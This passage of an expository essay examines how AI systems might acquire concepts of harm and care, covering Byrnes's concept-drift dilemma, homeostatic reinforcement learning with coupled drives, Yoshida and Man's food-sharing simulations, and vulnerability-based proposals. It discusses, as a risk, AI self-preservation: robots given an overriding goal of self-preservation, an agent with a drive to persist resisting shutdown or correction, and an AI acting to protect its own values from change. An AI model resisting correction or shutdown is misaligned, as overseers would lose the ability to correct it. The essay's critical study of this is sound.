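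Byrnes replied that the problem might not arise in brains, which forget less than artificial networks do when they learn something new. If it does arise, he doubted that there is a direct solution, because the predictor no longer has an independent signal of what the mother looks like. The predictor could train itself whenever it was more than 95% confident, which might keep it detecting the mother but might also make its errors steadily worse. A third possibility was that the mechanism switches off and the older bird stays with familiar geese for other reasons.

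By 2026 he saw this as a general dilemma, which he describes in *Notes*. Consider a hypothetical household robot that learned to find human distress unpleasant by watching people's faces. If its designers stop the training, its concepts may change while the reaction stays tied to the same internal pattern. A pattern that used to represent "crying" might come to represent "wet face", and the robot would then find the sight of swimmers unpleasant. If they continue the training, faces may stop being a reliable sign of distress. Once people start talking to the robot through avatars that always smile, it will wrongly learn that these people are never distressed.

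Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but would mostly choose to continue the training because people already live this way. Cannell prefers to rely on the learned concept alone once it is good enough, because he expects it to outperform the crude detector. Cannell's approach avoids the problem with the avatars, but the robot could still have the problem with the swimmers.

Byrnes also hopes that an AI with foresight would notice that its values were at risk and act to protect them. This might work for changes it can see coming, such as the avatars. A gradual shift in its own concepts would be harder to catch, because the AI would be using those same concepts to check. Keeping new technology away from the robot wouldn't be enough to prevent such a shift, since Byrnes thinks an AI's concepts could change considerably just from thinking about philosophy.

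## Agents with needs of their own as a basis for concepts of harm and care

Byrnes's household robot would find human distress unpleasant, although it might never be in distress itself. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and several collaborators doubt that this is enough, arguing that an agent has to be vulnerable before harm to others can matter to it. A stronger version of the claim is that the word "harm" can mean something only to an agent that can itself be harmed.

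### Whose goals?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) asked whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. They argued that a machine in an unpredictable world should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps the body's states within limits compatible with life. In people, feelings reflect how well this regulation is going. Man and Damasio proposed robots, inspired by soft robotics (building robots from flexible materials), that would regulate their own state and use an equivalent of feeling to judge their actions.

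Written rules, the usual alternative, can forbid a robot to injure people, but they don't make an injury matter to it.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticizes earlier designs on the grounds that calling an internal number "health" doesn't make a machine vulnerable. It presents a network whose choices affected its own ability to learn. The network classified handwritten digits and chose which ones to "ingest". Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. To decide, the network simulated two versions of itself on recent images, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and ingested the digit if the change improved its accuracy.

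A 7 is therefore good for this network when it needs to learn faster and bad when it needs to slow down. Harm depends on a thing's effect on the network's current state rather than its appearance, which is an advance on methods that try to detect harm from pixels.

The network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one when the digits' labels stayed the same. When the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, up to 500 times per pass through the data, it kept learning, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance. They didn't compare it with standard methods for adjusting a learning rate, so the advantage may have little to do with vulnerability. The published pseudocode also changes the learning rate according to the digit the network predicts. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 0, it gets the effect of a 0, so misreading a digit is less dangerous than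 the description of the design suggests.

### Reward as relief

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns the idea of a need into a formula. A drive, D, measures how far an agent's internal variables are from their set points, the values it needs to keep. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

where β is a fixed scale. Eating is rewarding to a hungry agent because it lowers the drive, and the same meal earns nothing when the agent is full.

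To make an agent care about a partner, a designer can add the partner's drive to its own with a weight c:

D = D(own) + c × D(partner)

Suppose that each drive is the squared distance from a set point of 1. The agent has an energy of 0.8, so its drive is 0.2² = 0.04. Its partner has an energy of 0.3 and a drive of 0.7² = 0.49. If the agent gives away 0.2, its own drive rises by 0.12 to 0.16, and its partner's falls by 0.24 to 0.25. Giving therefore benefits the agent only if 0.24c is greater than 0.12, so c must exceed 0.5. The table also shows a smaller and a larger gift.

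| Energy given away | Cost to the giver | Relief to the partner | Better than giving nothing if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The partner gains more than the giver loses because squaring gives large shortages disproportionate weight. With plain distances, the giver of 0.2 would lose exactly as much as the partner gained, and c would have to exceed 1.

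The weight c has the same role as the weight in Ullman and colleagues' definition of helping, except that the designer sets c, whereas their observer had to infer the weight. A negative c would make the partner's hunger rewarding to the agent, just as Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit makes an enemy's misery rewarding.

The formula also gives an agent no incentive to starve its partner and then feed it for the reward. The penalty for the rise in drive equals the reward for the later fall, and since learning agents usually count later rewards for less, the agent would end up worse off.

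### Feeding a partner

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) modeled a simulation on this behavior, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extended it to partners whose needs the agent has to infer.

In the simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, can't act. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The Possessor can eat the food, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores the Partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, and gave the Partner's drive a weight of 0.5 in the versions that included it.

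| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts as its own | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To pass food rarely |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | To pass food rarely |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To pass food more often when the Partner was low |

Only the affective and full versions kept both agents going for long. Without coupling, a Possessor does best to eat every time, even when it sees that the Partner is hungry, because passing food always risks a drop in its own energy. With coupling, restoring its own energy lowers the total drive by 2.94 and restoring the Partner's lowers it by 1.47, so it does best to eat first when both are hungry and to pass the food when only the Partner is.

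The second environment was a row of five positions with food at one end and the Partner at the other, so the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, both agents moved freely in a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7, on a scale where 0 was ideal and −1 was fatal, could no longer move and depended on its partner to feed it. Random accidents also disabled agents. In one run with affective empathy, an agent carried a food pellet back to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Without coupling, agents in these environments didn't learn to help either.

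This is weaker evidence than it seems that self-interest doesn't lead to care. A run ended for both agents as soon as one failed, so a Possessor rewarded for surviving would have had a reason to keep its Partner alive. But the reward counted only changes in drive, so a Possessor at its set point lost nothing when the run ended. The agents also discounted the future heavily, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. In the field, each agent could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, too rarely for the prospect of needing help to affect what it learned. The simulations therefore show that coupling is enough to produce helping in these small worlds. Yoshida and Man suggest that it is also a minimal requirement, but an agent trained to value its long-term survival might have learned to help without it.

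### Reading hunger from an expression

In these experiments, the Possessor received its Partner's hunger level as an input or as part of its reward. Yoshida and Man then removed this access. A fixed random network turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that the other agent could see. The Possessor trained a decoder network to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to the Partner's expression.

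This implements the argument from analogy as a program, and the designers guaranteed the argument's main assumption by giving both agents the same expression network. The table shows how many steps the pair lasted in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals. The Possessor with cognitive empathy received the decoded energy as an observation, and the one with full empathy also received it in its reward.

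| Decoder | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Full empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Possessor's own states | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Possessor with only cognitive empathy did little or nothing for it. Training the decoder clearly helped under full empathy, but under affective empathy the intervals for the trained and untrained decoders overlap. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained decoder to work at all and can't yet explain why it did. Perhaps its random output still changed with the Partner's energy, which would have given the Possessor something to respond to.

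Unlike a Partner in this simulation, a person can smile while starving, so a robot whose reward depended on decoded expressions might learn to make people smile instead of relieving their hunger. The decoder also wouldn't work for the wounded octopus, which doesn't express its condition the way the robot does.

### From mortality to care

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) called for AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic. They argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and that leaving out affect encouraged sociopathic behaviour. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* quotes Damasio, a co-author of the 2023 paper, as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

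The comparison with sociopaths only partly supports this proposal. As Crable notes, human sociopaths fear what might happen to them. They have bodies that need food and can feel pain, yet they feel little concern for anyone else. If they are the example to avoid, then making an agent vulnerable can't be enough to make it care about others.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to show how vulnerability could lead to care without a separate empathy mechanism. They start from two conditions, named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that an embodied agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the processes it uses to choose actions. The second is that the agent is mortal, because unless it acts, it will drift towards states it can't recover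 from.

An agent that has to avoid such states for a long time, in a world it can't fully predict, should keep its options open. The paper measures these options by empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A dead agent can't influence what happens next, so its empowerment is zero.

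Other agents can add to these options or remove them. Suppose a robot can bring about four outcomes alone and eight with a working partner. Repairing a broken partner then raises the robot's empowerment from two bits to three, so the robot has a selfish reason to do it. But if the partner could never contribute anything, the robot would gain nothing by repairing it. Christov-Moore and colleagues open their paper with the prospect of robots in eldercare, where the people who most need help may have the least to offer in return.

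They answer that the boundary of the self can move. An embodied agent controls even its own body imperfectly, and it may come to treat another agent that reliably coordinates with it as part of itself. This might explain loyalty to a long-standing partner, but it seems less able to explain care for a patient with dementia, whose behaviour may be neither reliable nor coordinated with anyone else's.

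The paper reports no experiments of its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's simulations as the most direct support for their account of care, but in those simulations the designers moved the boundary of the self by adding the Partner's drive to the reward, and it didn't move during learning. The paper also cites a simulation of an agent that tries to keep its future as varied as possible and gives up some of its own freedom so that a pet can move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it behaved this way when its representation of the world included the pet's states, which seems to be another form of coupling.

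### What the agent's own needs contribute

In the formula for the coupled drive, the partner's term makes the agent help. If a designer deleted the agent's own drive and kept c × D(partner), giving away 0.2 would lower the total drive at any positive value of c, because the giver's own loss would no longer count. An agent with no needs would therefore be more generous than one with needs. Yoshida and Man kept the Possessor's own drive in all four conditions, so their results can't show that a caring agent has to be vulnerable.

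An agent's own needs may still be useful in other ways. They stop it from giving away so much that it can't help anyone later. In the experiment with expressions, they also supplied the training signal, since the Possessor learned what hunger looks like by being hungry. But a decoder could learn the same thing from labelled recordings, which is roughly how Byrnes would connect an AI to human feelings.

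An agent's own needs also provide examples of harm, such as running out of energy or losing the ability to move. They are a poor guide to harms that disturb no regulated variable, such as a stranger reading someone's diary. Relief is also not always a benefit. A cigarette relieves a smoker's craving even though smoking harms the smoker. An agent that has never been harmed might still learn about harm from others, as people born blind learn about sight.

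The agent didn't choose how much weight to give its partner's needs, whatever its own needs contribute. This violates Taddeo and Floridi's condition as plainly as the iCub's list of likes and dislikes did. A defender can reply that nobody chooses their own sympathy either, and that if Byrnes is right, genes install much of it. The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up part of what makes the vulnerability argument attractive, because Christov-Moore and colleagues want care to follow from the conditions under which an agent lives and not from a value that someone imposes on it. Yoshida and Man are more cautious, and take their first results to suggest that helping needs some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

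### Robots that protect themselves

Without that extra motivation, a machine built to preserve itself may do only that. Man, Damasio and Neven raise this worry and repeat Man and Damasio's 2019 proposal to give such machines more feelings, so that they can understand the self-interest of others. But the Possessor with cognitive empathy had direct access to its Partner's hunger and still let the Partner starve. The proposal works only if empathy includes being affected by the other's state.

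Even then, the amount of protection depends on c. At the value Yoshida and Man used, the agent counts its own need twice as heavily as its partner's, so in a severe enough conflict it will put itself first.

Switching an agent off can create this kind of conflict. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But shared vulnerability doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two people in a lifeboat with one bottle of water may fight over it because both need it to survive.

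### Bodies and feelings

Ma and Narayanan question whether survival has a special role. They agree that an agent needs some grounded way to rank states as better or worse, since a system that only predicts symbols treats all states alike. But they see survival as one difficult, long-term goal among many. They imagine a bodiless language model that has to earn money online, using its own files as memory and asking a person for help when it needs to. It could learn from success and failure without having a bodily state to regulate.

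Their argument is about intelligence, and they say explicitly that an uncaring program could be intelligent, so it doesn't show that such an agent would care about anyone. But the argument does make it hard to insist on a physical body. Man and colleagues' digit classifier also has no body, and it regulates its own learning rate. If this regulation counts as having a need, software can have needs.

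*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to how animals acquire their knowledge. Even simple animals need a model of their own internal state to regulate it, and human language builds on models that people form by acting in the world. Current robots often start from a language model and add other components to it. Pezzulo and colleagues see this as the reverse of human development and think that training through social interaction might help machines learn human norms. Human development shows that the biological order works, but it doesn't rule out other orders.

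Regulation also doesn't require feeling. A thermostat set to 20 degrees reduces the difference between the room's temperature and its set point, but hardly anyone thinks it suffers in a cold room. Yoshida and Man would say that a thermostat isn't vulnerable, because they define a vulnerable agent as one that finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens. The Possessor in their first environment doesn't meet this definition, since it can eat as easily with low energy as with high energy. The agents in the two-dimensional field do meet it, because a starving agent can't move to reach food. But a phone that slows down as its battery drains, and so takes longer to find its owner the nearest charging point, comes fairly close to meeting it too.

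Nerdist quotes Man and Damasio's conclusion that homeostatic robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never have inner experience in the human sense. This may be enough for behaviour, because a coupled agent will carry food to its partner whether or not it feels anything. But if vulnerability did bring feeling, engineers who gave robots needs in order to protect people would also be making more beings that could suffer.
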